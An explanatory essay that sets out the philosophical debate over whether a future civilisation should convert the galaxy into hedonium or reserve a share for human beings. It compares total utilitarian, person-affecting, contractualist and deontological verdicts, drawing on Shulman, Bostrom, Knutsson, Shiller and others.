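# Turning the galaxy into hedonium or keeping part of it for human beings: the utilitarian and contractualist verdicts

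## The question, where it comes from and the terms it uses

Hedonium is hypothetical matter organised to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible per unit of resources. Suppose a future civilisation knows how to make it and can use the whole Milky Way. It could turn the entire galaxy into hedonium, including every planet and every human body, or it could leave part of the galaxy to human beings, who would go on living there more or less as they pleased. Which outcome is better, and would it be wrong to bring about the first?

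The case helps distinguish two ways of thinking about morality that agree on most everyday matters. A utilitarian who adds up pleasure seems bound to prefer complete conversion, since any star left to human beings could have produced more pleasure as hedonium. A contractualist asks what people could agree to, or could justify to one another, and seems free to reject a plan that begins by killing them.

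### Two passages from 2012

The researcher Carl Shulman compared the utilitarian and contractualist verdicts in a 2012 blog post replying to a request for counterarguments to utilitarianism. Most of the post is about smaller questions. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued that anyone who would ruin a good suit to save a drowning child should make similar sacrifices for poor children abroad. Shulman answered that saving the child probably involves no sacrifice, because grateful parents are likely to reward the rescuer. He argued that many demanding moral rules work like fire insurance: people endorse them because, before knowing who will need help, nearly everyone expects to gain. He then listed disputes in which this reasoning and utilitarianism give different answers. Two of them concern the galaxy, and he makes a different claim about each.

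The first, about hedonium, starts from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets more welfare from each unit of resources than from the last, so a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman reasoned that human beings probably do not generate pleasure as efficiently as possible, so hedonium could stand in for the monster. A utilitarian would then judge it better to convert the entire galaxy to hedonium, including the bodies and resources of all minds descended from humans, than to leave humans a portion to enjoy "for a few hundred billion years". But hedonium might be a bare program, with no senses, memory or personality and no ability to act as a moral agent. Shulman thought contractualists would have much less reason to take such a program into account for its own sake, "conditioned on the knowledge that one was a person".

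The second passage is about a future that has gone badly by utilitarian standards. Either the creatures that dominate it are unconscious or much less happy than hedonium would be on the same resources, or fruitless competition uses up most of what there is. From a contractualist perspective, Shulman wrote, such a future "might be OK" so long as current humans received "some small share of the total resources" and lived for a billion years in reward and eudaimonia (flourishing). Shulman added a premise that the hedonium passage does not use, the diminishing marginal utility of lifespan, which means that each added year is worth less to a person the longer they have already lived. If that is true, a long but finite life might give a person nearly everything worth having, and a small share of the resources could support it, though Shulman did not say how small.

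The two claims are easily merged into a third, which Shulman made in neither place, that a contractualist should be content with a galaxy of hedonium so long as human beings keep a small part of it. This third claim seems close to the second passage, because a contractualist who can tolerate a joyless or wasteful remainder could presumably tolerate a blissful one. The philosopher David Pearce came closer to proposing it outright. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, he wrote that a classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all accessible matter, "not least human and nonhuman animals". As a compromise, he proposed converting everything except a "negligible island" of minds that go on living richly happy lives, on the ground that most people who refuse conversion would not care what happened to inert matter far away. This report calls the part set aside for human beings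 in such an arrangement the reserved share.

Shulman, who does not present the contractualist verdicts as a creed, closes the post by saying that he still has personal sympathy for the utilitarian view in many domains, including the ones listed.

### What hedonium would be

The word "hedonium" comes from Shulman (2012), *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* The post starts with computronium, which is matter turned into the best computing hardware that a mature technology could build. Hedonium is computronium running whatever software produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is the counterpart for pain. Shulman argued that if a civilisation spent a nontrivial part of a galaxy's resources on either, human and animal life would make up a "negligible" part of the total pleasure and pain.

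Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagined an artificial intelligence whose only goal is pleasure and which fills its computronium with digital minds, conscious minds that run on a computer. To save resources, it leaves out every faculty not needed for pleasure, which might include memory, perception, language and the ability to plan. It could also simulate minds coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of one machine. Hedonium made this way is a problem for contractualists in particular, because a mind without language or foresight cannot accept terms, refuse them or keep to them.

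The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, describes hedonium, also called "orgasmium", as a homogeneous substance of limited consciousness in constant bliss. That makes uniformity and simplicity part of the definition, whereas for Shulman and Bostrom they are guesses about what would be efficient. If billions of varied and thoughtful lives produced the most pleasure per joule, those lives would be hedonium by the definition used here, and the example would be much less horrifying. "Utilitronium" is sometimes a synonym, but, as the EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes, it can also cover whatever a given utilitarian theory counts as good, such as satisfied preferences.

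A more serious difficulty with the definition is that "pleasure per unit of energy" presupposes a unit of pleasure, and Knutsson (2017) objected that nobody has said what the unit is. On this view, asking how much pleasure a joule can produce is like asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until someone says what counts as one unit of fear. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice, but it is unclear what that would mean for optimised hardware, and a machine built to maximise noticeable differences might seem to score well on the measure without producing correspondingly more pleasure.

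Knutsson criticised Shulman's suggestion that pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce, which needs a common scale for both. The choice about the galaxy requires only that amounts of pleasure add up across minds and that some arrangement of matter would yield much more pleasure than human life does. Someone who doubts even that will find the utilitarian side of the problem ill-defined. Knutsson also corrected a common misreading by explaining that hedonium maximises the sum of pleasure, and the largest sum might come from a vast number of mild pleasures instead of a few overwhelming ones.

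### The moral views

Total hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering, no matter who feels them, and that people ought to bring that outcome about. The view is aggregative, meaning that benefits to different beings add up, so enough small ones can outweigh a large one. It also makes no distinction between making an existing person happier and creating a new happy being, since both add to the sum.

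A person-affecting view denies the last point. It holds that people owe benefits to those who exist or will exist anyway, and have no duty to create happy beings. Someone who accepts this could also believe that pleasure is the only good thing in life and still see no reason to convert a single person into hedonium, because programs that nobody has made are not missing anything. So one can resist the complete conversion without appealing to a contract. This is awkward for the contractualist, whose argument may rest entirely on leaving out the uncreated beings, with the contract adding nothing to it.

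Contractualism is a family of views on which right and wrong depend on principles that people could agree to or could not reasonably reject. Three of these views are relevant here, and they do not obviously imply the same verdict on how to use the galaxy.

In David Gauthier's 1986 theory, self-interested people who know who they are and what they own bargain their way to moral rules because each of them does better with cooperation than without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, they agree on the terms that minimize the largest concession any party makes, measured against what that party could ideally have hoped for.

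In the veil version, people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil takes away all knowledge of their personal characteristics and of their ideas about what makes a life good. John Rawls thought that they would make the worst-off position as good as possible. *Original position arguments* recounts that John Harsanyi instead gave every outcome an equal probability and concluded that they would choose the highest average utility.

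T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism has no veil of ignorance and relies instead on justification to each person. An act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. People can object only on their own behalf, so many lesser complaints cannot add up to outweigh one person's weightier complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* treats this as one of the main contrasts with utilitarianism.

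Shulman's post draws on Gauthier and Rawls, and the condition in its hedonium passage concerns Rawls's veil of ignorance. The chooser may be ignorant of a great deal but knows that he or she is a person and not a pleasure program. Shulman pointed out that a theorist could also remove the knowledge that one will exist, and merely possible beings would then start to count. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much the people behind the veil know.

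### One galaxy or twenty billion

The Milky Way contains about 100 billion stars, though some estimates are four times as high. Far more matter is within reach in principle, but the accelerating expansion of space sets a limit, because light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts it at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that it encloses about 20 billion galaxies (rounded from 17.5 billion to reflect the uncertainty), with between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones astronomers can now observe.

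Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could go a tenth as far as light in every direction, so they could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or some 20 million galaxies. Delay matters much less than speed, because about three galaxies move out of reach each year, a loss of one part in five billion.

Ord's count assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. That assumption is in some doubt. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, used recent survey data to fit a simple model in which dark energy has lately weakened, and found a 93.8% probability, given the chosen data and starting assumptions, that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe collapse. However, *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets* (2025) concluded that the standard model, with constant dark energy,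 remains statistically robust, and called the evidence for change moderate. A collapsing universe would have no event horizon of the kind Ord describes, so both the number of reachable galaxies and the time available to use them would have to be recalculated. Twenty billion reachable galaxies is the best current figure, but it could be badly wrong.

Shulman's first passage is about dividing the galaxy and his second is about dividing total resources, so a "small share" means a different amount in each. One per cent of the Milky Way is a billion stars, roughly one for every eight people now alive, while one per cent of everything reachable is 200 million galaxies.

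The total stock of resources does not affect a strict utilitarian's verdict. Total hedonistic utilitarianism is linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources, used in the best way, make an outcome twice as good. Withholding a billion stars from hedonium therefore loses the same amount of pleasure, and is equally objectionable, whether the stock is one galaxy or twenty billion. The matter and energy needed for a human life of a billion years do not increase with the number of galaxies, so human beings would need a smaller share of a larger stock. If they kept the whole Milky Way, they would hold everything in the one-galaxy version of the problem and about one part in twenty billion in the other. That difference matters a good deal to anyone who is only half persuaded of utilitarianism or who has to bargain with utilitarians.

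A traveller who goes more than half the distance to the event horizon can never return, and Ord estimates that only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for their matter to be brought back to the Milky Way. Turning the other nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies into hedonium would therefore take no matter that people who stay in the Milky Way could ever have used.

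## The utilitarian argument, premise by premise

### Bostrom's arithmetic

The largest numbers in this debate come from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), a short paper on a different question. Bostrom asked what utilitarians should make of the fact that nobody lives around the stars near us. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computer powered by a single star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. One star could therefore run 10<sup>25</sup> simulated human minds, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If a life lasts about a century, every century in which the supercluster stays empty means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom also assumed 10<sup>10</sup>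 biological humans around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and every second it stays empty would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes hardly any of that time, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion.

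In this paper Bostrom imagined a future full of people, and he did not argue for hedonium. His simulated people have experiences that they could not tell apart from ordinary human ones. He also thought that anyone who values friendship, noble character or beauty should accept the argument, so long as these goods can be added together and do not count for less because they come later.

### The five premises

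Getting from a galaxy full of people to a galaxy with none takes a longer argument, with these premises:

1. Welfare adds up across beings, and the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum.
2. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
3. Minds built for the purpose would get far more pleasure out of given resources than human beings can.
4. The pleasure of beings who might be created counts as much as the pleasure of those who already exist.
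5. People ought to bring about the best outcome open to them.

Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, expresses the claim that welfare adds up as V(O) = u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + … + u<sub>n</sub>, where O is an outcome with n individuals and each u is the welfare of one of them. The formula makes sense only if we can compare welfare between individuals and say, for instance, that one has twice as much as another. The claim about pleasure is ethical hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines as the view that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines the duty to do what is best in a way that most utilitarians would recognise: an act is right if and only if it results in at least as great a sum of well-being as any other available act.

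Together, these premises imply that human beings should keep none of the galaxy. Suppose the galaxy has N stars, a star turned into hedonium yields *a* units of pleasure, and a star left to people yields *h*. If people keep *r* stars, the total is (N − r)a + rh, which equals Na − r(a − h). As long as *a* is larger than *h*, each star that people keep lowers the total, so the total is highest when they keep none.

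The argument works however small the gap between *a* and *h*. If hedonium were only one per cent better than human life at turning starlight into pleasure, the best reserve would still be zero. The words "far more" in the efficiency premise therefore affect how much pleasure a reserve would sacrifice, but not whether a utilitarian should grant one. The first resources people get, which keep them fed and healthy, presumably yield more pleasure than later ones, so *h* is highest when the reserve is small. Hedonium must therefore yield more pleasure than even the most productive use people could make of a little energy. The argument also assumes that people are no longer useful, since utilitarians would keep human engineers for as long as hedonium needed them.

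Rejecting hedonism does little to protect human beings. The other four premises, with "welfare" in place of "pleasure", are enough to justify replacing them, and hedonism only determines what replaces them. Someone who thinks that a good life consists in getting what one wants could fill the galaxy with minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Someone who values knowledge or achievement could fill the galaxy with tireless scholars.

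### The galaxy case in numbers

Bostrom's assumptions give the following populations, all alive at one time:

| | Stars | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| The Milky Way | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| The Virgo Supercluster | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |

Every row has 10<sup>15</sup> simulated minds for each biological human, assuming no one has redesigned minds to feel more pleasure. If people kept one per cent of the Milky Way, they would displace 10<sup>34</sup> minds.

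The ratio of 10<sup>15</sup> simulated minds to each human being mostly reflects how little starlight Bostrom's biological humans use, not how many minds each human being prevents from existing. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, which is at most 40 watts for each of 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds. That is about twice what a human brain uses and less than half of what a resting body uses. Ten billion people on planets catch almost none of the light, and the rest goes to waste. If people instead built enough habitats to catch all of it, and each person needed 10,000 watts for food and everything else, roughly the rate at which an American uses energy today, the Sun could support 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> people. The same energy would then support only about 250 simulated minds for each human being.

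Eight billion people living on 10,000 watts each would displace about two trillion simulated minds, or 250 per person. If they kept the whole Sun for themselves, they would displace 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup> per person. A strict utilitarian would favor the simulated minds in either case, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone inclined to give human beings some extra weight.

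### Are purpose-built minds more efficient?

The argument that redesign would bring a further gain comes mainly from Shulman and Bostrom. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and list nine ways a digital mind might become one. Some of these give little support to the premise that the argument for hedonium needs.

Digital minds could soon outnumber people, because a computer can copy an adult digital mind almost at once, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and years to raise. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that greater numbers are not evidence of greater efficiency. A large population may enjoy more total pleasure simply because it uses more resources.

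The appeal to speed has a similar weakness. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that a faster mind needs more hardware, and according to a source they cite, doubling the speed takes close to twice as much. In that case, a given machine yields about the same number of subjective years whether it runs one fast mind or a thousand slow ones.

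The resources needed to sustain each mind are more relevant. A digital mind needs no farmland, plumbing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the possible difference by imagining that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120. According to the same EA Forum post, they give hardly any evidence that digital minds would be cheaper, beyond alluding to the falling price of hardware. The ratio of 250 worked out above is of the same order, which is mildly reassuring, but it depends on a rough estimate of the brain's processing power and on a figure for a star's computing power that Bostrom took from an unpublished manuscript.

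The most speculative route is to widen the range of pleasure itself. A person who stays in a fire can lose all prospect of reproducing within moments, but no single meal or sexual encounter can improve that prospect nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and it also dulls pleasures through boredom and habit. An engineer would not be bound by natural selection and could perhaps build minds whose pleasures are as good as the worst torments are bad. The EA Forum post expresses doubt that the greatest possible intensity can differ between conscious minds. It also suggests that a mind which never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That would be a serious fault in a digital colleague, but not in hedonium, whose only purpose is to experience pleasure.

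Perhaps the best argument for the efficiency premise concerns the size of minds and requires no figures. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the most efficient way to produce it is to build vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. Human-sized minds would be best only if efficiency happened to peak at our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be somewhat surprising. Even then, much of the human brain would be dispensable. A large part of it processes detailed visual information, yet blind people appear to be as aware as anyone else. This argument may be enough for the utilitarian verdict, which requires only that *some* arrangement of matter do better than human beings.

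Knutsson points out that comparisons of energy efficiency leave out the resources needed to make the optimised hardware and its software, and the difficulty of doing so. This omission matters for a project lasting decades, but over billions of years a civilisation could recover almost any amount of resources used in construction, provided it knew what to build.

### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides some evidence on whether digital minds are feasible. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The questions covered only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

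The median participant thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle and 50% likely that they will exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad then asked everyone to suppose that the first one is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, and the mean answer for a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

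Participants were much more skeptical about super-beneficiaries, which the survey defined as digital minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. They estimated the share of all digital welfare that such minds would account for ten years after the first digital mind. The median estimate was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was zero. Some saw technical barriers or no commercial reason to build such minds. Others doubted that welfare increases in proportion to computing power, or that "1,000 times the welfare of a human" means anything.

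These answers support the assumption that computers can feel, though Caviola and Saad warn that their recruitment probably favoured people who already took digital minds seriously. The answers are weaker evidence about efficiency, because participants were forecasting a single decade and nobody asked them how much pleasure a mature technology could get from a joule. The survey also left out very simple minds, which hedonium might consist of. One participant did estimate the brain's processing power at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a hundredth of Bostrom's figure. If that is right, each star could run a hundred times as many minds as he supposed.

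### The utility monster and the weight of numbers

Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which would require us to give it everything. Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that such a creature is hard to imagine, because its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the lives of the best-off people. But he thought that a large enough number of people could raise the same problem. We can easily imagine one more life as good as our own, and there is no conceptual limit on how many such lives there could be.

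In the galaxy case, the number of minds is enough to make the utilitarian argument. Keeping the Sun for people would deprive 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds of it. Even if those minds were no happier than ordinary people, their loss would far exceed anything that eight billion people could enjoy. Caviola and Saad's participants mostly doubted that super-beneficiaries would matter soon, but they expected digital welfare on the scale of a trillion humans, so they were in effect forecasting Parfit's version of the utility monster. Some participants argued that superhuman pleasure is a confused idea, but that objection does little to weaken an argument based on the number of minds.

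Relying on numbers can lead to what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. A galaxy of hedonium would be an extreme instance of it if very mild pleasures turned out to take the fewest resources to produce. Some philosophers accept the conclusion. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion* defends it as true and objects to the name as slander. Other philosophers take the conclusion as proof that something is wrong with adding up welfare, and they have the same reason to reject the utilitarian verdict on the galaxy.

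### Beings who do not exist yet

Person-affecting views reject the premise that possible beings count as much as existing ones. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Such views even imply a duty not to create super-beneficiaries if creating them would harm existing people.

The usual reply to a strict person-affecting view uses the example of climate change. A serious climate policy alters where people live and work, and therefore who has children with whom and when. After some generations, the population would be made up of entirely different people. If the present generation burns all its coal, the people of 2300 will live in a hotter world, but none of them can complain of being worse off, because under a cleaner policy other people would have existed instead. The strict view therefore gives no reason to protect them,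 and it may even count against a policy that burdens the living. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject the strict view for this reason.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* turns the same thought into an argument for creating better beings. Most people agree that it is wrong to seriously harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even when our choice determines who those generations will be. But a choice that changes who will exist doesn't make any particular future individual worse off, so "harming" future generations in this case can only mean choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller infers that we have a similar reason to choose the future with more well-being whenever we would sacrifice comparatively little by doing so.

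The climate reply is weaker than it looks because it conflates two claims that *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* separates. The first is that an act can be good only if it makes somebody better off, which the climate case seems to refute. The second is that adding happy people to the world is neutral. This claim is enough to resist the argument for hedonium, and it could be true even if the first is false. Someone might believe that if there are going to be people in 2300, they should be well off, and also that there is no need for more of them.

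Neutrality has its own difficulty, which the philosopher John Broome has called greediness and which Mogensen mentions in passing. Suppose that adding a happy being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Killing everyone on Earth makes things worse, but it does not follow that killing everyone and then adding 10<sup>36</sup> blissful minds is also worse, even though the addition is neutral. Neutrality of this kind means that one cannot rank the outcomes before and after the addition, and if the addition is large enough, the overall result may be neither better nor worse than leaving people alone, despite the killing. A believer in neutrality could therefore say that the conversion is not an improvement but might be unable to say that it is bad.

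The person-affecting objection applies only to creating super-beneficiaries. Once they exist, they count like anyone else. Everything people own could then go toward faster hardware, which could benefit these existing minds by giving them many more subjective years. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humanity ought at that point to hand over all its resources and perish, unless it is still useful. A person-affecting utilitarian who wants to keep the galaxy for people therefore has to stop anyone from making the first hedonium, because the minds in even a small amount of it would have a claim to the rest of the galaxy if they could gain from further resources.

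### Killing the people who are there

The argument has so far treated the present population as a use of resources, but it must also address the fact that complete conversion would kill them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on human extinction into three kinds. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Further-loss views add that the loss of everything humanity might have become is bad too, and pro-extinctionist views hold that extinction would be better than survival. Total utilitarianism can fall into either of the last two categories, because it treats extinction as an immense further loss if nothing comes after us and as an improvement if hedonium does.

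Philosophers have long made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. Knutsson argued that traditional utilitarians can't fairly make this objection, because their own theory is open to a similar one. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all sentient beings and replace them with others, such as brains in vats or sentient machines, so that the future sum of well-being is slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims already live without any suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Turning the galaxy into hedonium is the same kind of case with an enormous gain, so a utilitarian might think it easier to defend.

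One reply is that being replaced is not so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier successors, and pictured a night sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind. Knutsson also argues that people most readily accept killings that prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, and that making new beings happy is not a comparable justification. That seems right as a report of what most people think. But Knutsson is not neutral, because he denies that positive well-being exists, and on that view hedonium would have no value.

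Shiller proposes replacing humanity without killing anyone. He argues that once artificial creatures can have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction by having artificial children instead of biological ones, or by letting each generation be much smaller than the last. He rules out forcing this on anyone. Unlike hedonium, the successors he imagines would fall in love and write novels. He allows that a token number of human beings might live on in small communities for the sake of diversity, but he does not say that people owe themselves such communities or have a right to them.

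A strict utilitarian could not accept Shiller's timetable. Leaving the Sun to the last generation for a century would forgo 10<sup>25</sup> simulated lives to spare about 10<sup>10</sup> people. The loss is a vanishingly small fraction of what the galaxy could produce, but a utilitarian compares totals, not fractions. And if medicine had ended ageing, as in Shulman's scenario of people who live for a billion years, waiting for everyone to die would take much longer than a century.

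### Rules, risk and doubt

Utilitarians have also replied that in real life killing everyone would never be the best option, because people would resist and retaliate, and an agent who threatened them would lose the cooperation it needed for its other aims. Knutsson agrees that utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise, and that a careful and peaceful approach is plausibly best for them. But these reasons hold only while people can obstruct the agent. The galaxy case assumes a civilisation that can rebuild star systems, and in some such futures nobody on Earth could obstruct it.

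A more sophisticated version of the reply, associated with R. M. Hare, is that people do the most good by following firm rules, such as the one against killing, instead of calculating. Knutsson gives several answers. The rules are only a means, so killing everyone could still be the right act even if good people would never do it. The best rules also vary from person to person, and it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be ready to make an exception when the stakes are vast. If utilitarians should ever calculate, surely they should do so when deciding what to do with a galaxy. These answers are damaging, though a utilitarian could reasonably say that if leaders who are ready to kill everyone did so, it would usually be by mistake.

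Someone who maximises expected pleasure has no reason to keep some people as insurance against the possibility that hedonium feels nothing. Suppose that the energy needed for one human could run 250 simulated minds, and that these minds, if they feel anything, are as happy as people. Converting everything is then best if the chance that computers can feel is above one in 250, or 0.4%, and a galaxy of biological humans with no simulated minds is best if the chance is below that. A mixture is never uniquely best, whatever the chance. Doubt about morality is harder to handle. Shulman and Bostrom write that, depending on the method used, a person who is unsure about the ethics of creating new beings might conclude either that all resources should go to super-beneficiaries or that at least some should go to existing humans. They find the second conclusion more plausible.

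Doubt gives utilitarians a strong reason to wait. Bostrom estimates that lowering the risk of total failure by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth a delay of a million years. Filling the galaxy with matter that feels nothing would be a total failure. A utilitarian who believed that more research could reduce that risk should therefore leave human beings alone for a very long time, but only until the research is finished.

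### Doing less than the best

The remaining way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that people must do what is best. Mogensen reports that Parfit suggested this about the demands that future generations seem to place on the living. We could limit the sacrifices that morality can require of us instead of discounting the interests of future people. The best-known proposal of this kind is Samuel Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative, which lets each person count their own welfare *k* times as heavily as a stranger's.

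Mogensen argues that when the future is large enough, no reasonable value of *k* is high enough. His examples concern reducing the risk of extinction, but the same test applies to the galaxy. If ten billion people keep one star among them, each displaces 10<sup>15</sup> minds, so *k* would have to be at least 10<sup>15</sup>. With a prerogative that strong, nobody would have a duty to run more than a one-in-a-million risk of death to save a billion strangers, which is hard to believe. But if each person keeps only 10,000 watts and hedonium is no happier than an ordinary mind, a *k* of 250 is enough. That value implies that nobody has to accept more than a one-in-250 risk of death to save a single stranger, which many people would find reasonable. If redesign made each mind a thousand times happier, *k* would have to be 250,000 even for this small reserve.

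A prerogative also only permits people to refuse to give up their energy, but doesn't make it wrong for a utilitarian with no stake in the matter to take that energy. That requires a constraint, such as a right not to be killed or robbed. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which judge acts partly by such constraints, often forbid redistributing what belongs to others. One can accept such a constraint and still agree completely with utilitarians about which outcomes are better. The resulting view would protect people's lives and whatever they already own, but it might not protect the other 100 billion stars, since it is not obvious that anyone owns them.

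Scalar utilitarianism goes further and has no concept of duty. It ranks acts as better or worse than one another but does not class any as right or wrong. Shiller's conclusion is similar, since he leaves open whether people have an obligation to replace themselves and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do. A scalar utilitarian therefore does not have to call it wrong for people to keep the Sun, but must still rank that outcome below complete conversion, and the gap between the two grows the longer people stay.

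## Whether endless identical pleasure is the best use of resources

Limiting what morality can demand doesn't change the utilitarian ranking of galaxies, which puts complete conversion first. Someone who wants to reach a different ranking while still adding up welfare has to change how welfare is calculated, for example by arguing that pleasure is the wrong thing to count or that the trillionth copy of a pleasure is worth less than the first.

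### Pleasure without a life around it

An EA Forum post, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, argues that utilitarians have conflated two aims, producing pleasure and producing happy lives. The two hardly differ at present, because the only way to add pleasure is to improve the life of some person or animal. Advanced technology would separate them. In the post's example, a computer simulates a man about to propose and his experience of hearing his girlfriend say yes, then repeats those moments endlessly. This would take far fewer resources than simulating the whole relationship each time. If the pleasure that took the fewest resources to produce turned out to be that of a butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, a hedonist would have to fill the galaxy with butterflies that exist only for a moment.

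An engineer might get more pleasure out of the same hardware by isolating each simulated person, because social contact takes computation and memory. In an online game, 100 players who never meet need one connection each to the server, but when they gather in one place the system must also keep track of 4,950 pairs. Simulated people who knew one another would also need memory to model everyone they knew.

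A hedonist could reply that none of this will happen, perhaps because pleasure requires consciousness and consciousness requires something like a human life. The post answers with an analogy. Suppose someone believes that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits that it would be worthless in a world where it had nothing to do with welfare. That admission shows that they don't value GDP for itself, however closely it tracks welfare in practice. Likewise, anyone who would reject the butterflies even if they were the most efficient source of pleasure already believes that something besides pleasure matters.

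One hedonist who commented on the post called it the most compelling criticism they had come across, but expected the best mental states to be rich experiences. They also guessed that the amount a mind can enjoy grows faster than the computing power it uses, so the best future would contain interconnected minds that keep growing. This is a guess about engineering, so the GDP analogy applies to it too. If the guess is right, the most efficient galaxy contains a few enormous minds, which is no better for human beings than a galaxy of butterflies.

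I expect a determined hedonist would do better to ask about pain. A looped moment of agony seems terrible even if the creature feeling it has no plans, no memories and no life beyond that moment. If agony can be bad without a surrounding life, it is not obvious why bliss should need one to be good.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, also commenting, noted that a hedonist might mean either that pleasure matters fundamentally, wherever it occurs, or that it matters because it is good for individuals, who matter fundamentally. Chappell prefers the second view, which fits ordinary concern for other people better but protects human beings only if a momentary butterfly is too slight to count as an individual.

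Utilitarians could stipulate that pleasure counts only as part of something like a human life. According to the post, this would meet its worry, but whatever makes a life necessary may turn out to be valuable in its own right, and the stipulation might leave out the pleasures of some animals. Armstrong (2015) raised a related doubt in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, arguing that a process has genuine understanding only if its symbols correspond to things in the world, so copying descriptions of happy states might not add any happiness. That is a fair worry about the looped proposal, where there is no girlfriend, but it seems less troubling for a simple pleasure such as warmth, which doesn't have to be about anything.

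### Superhuman flourishing

Many philosophers reject hedonism in favour of an "objective list" of things that make a life go well, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Human beings have these things, which hedonium lacks, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could surpass people on nearly every item on the usual list.

Knowledge is the good in which digital minds could most easily surpass humans. They could also be more virtuous, since a digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect desire to act on it, whereas every adult human has moral lapses. Friendship might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, all of which digital minds could have with more friends and for much longer. On one theory of achievement, the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans with many layers of sub-plans. A mind that never lost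 interest or got distracted could carry out plans of this kind that no person could finish.

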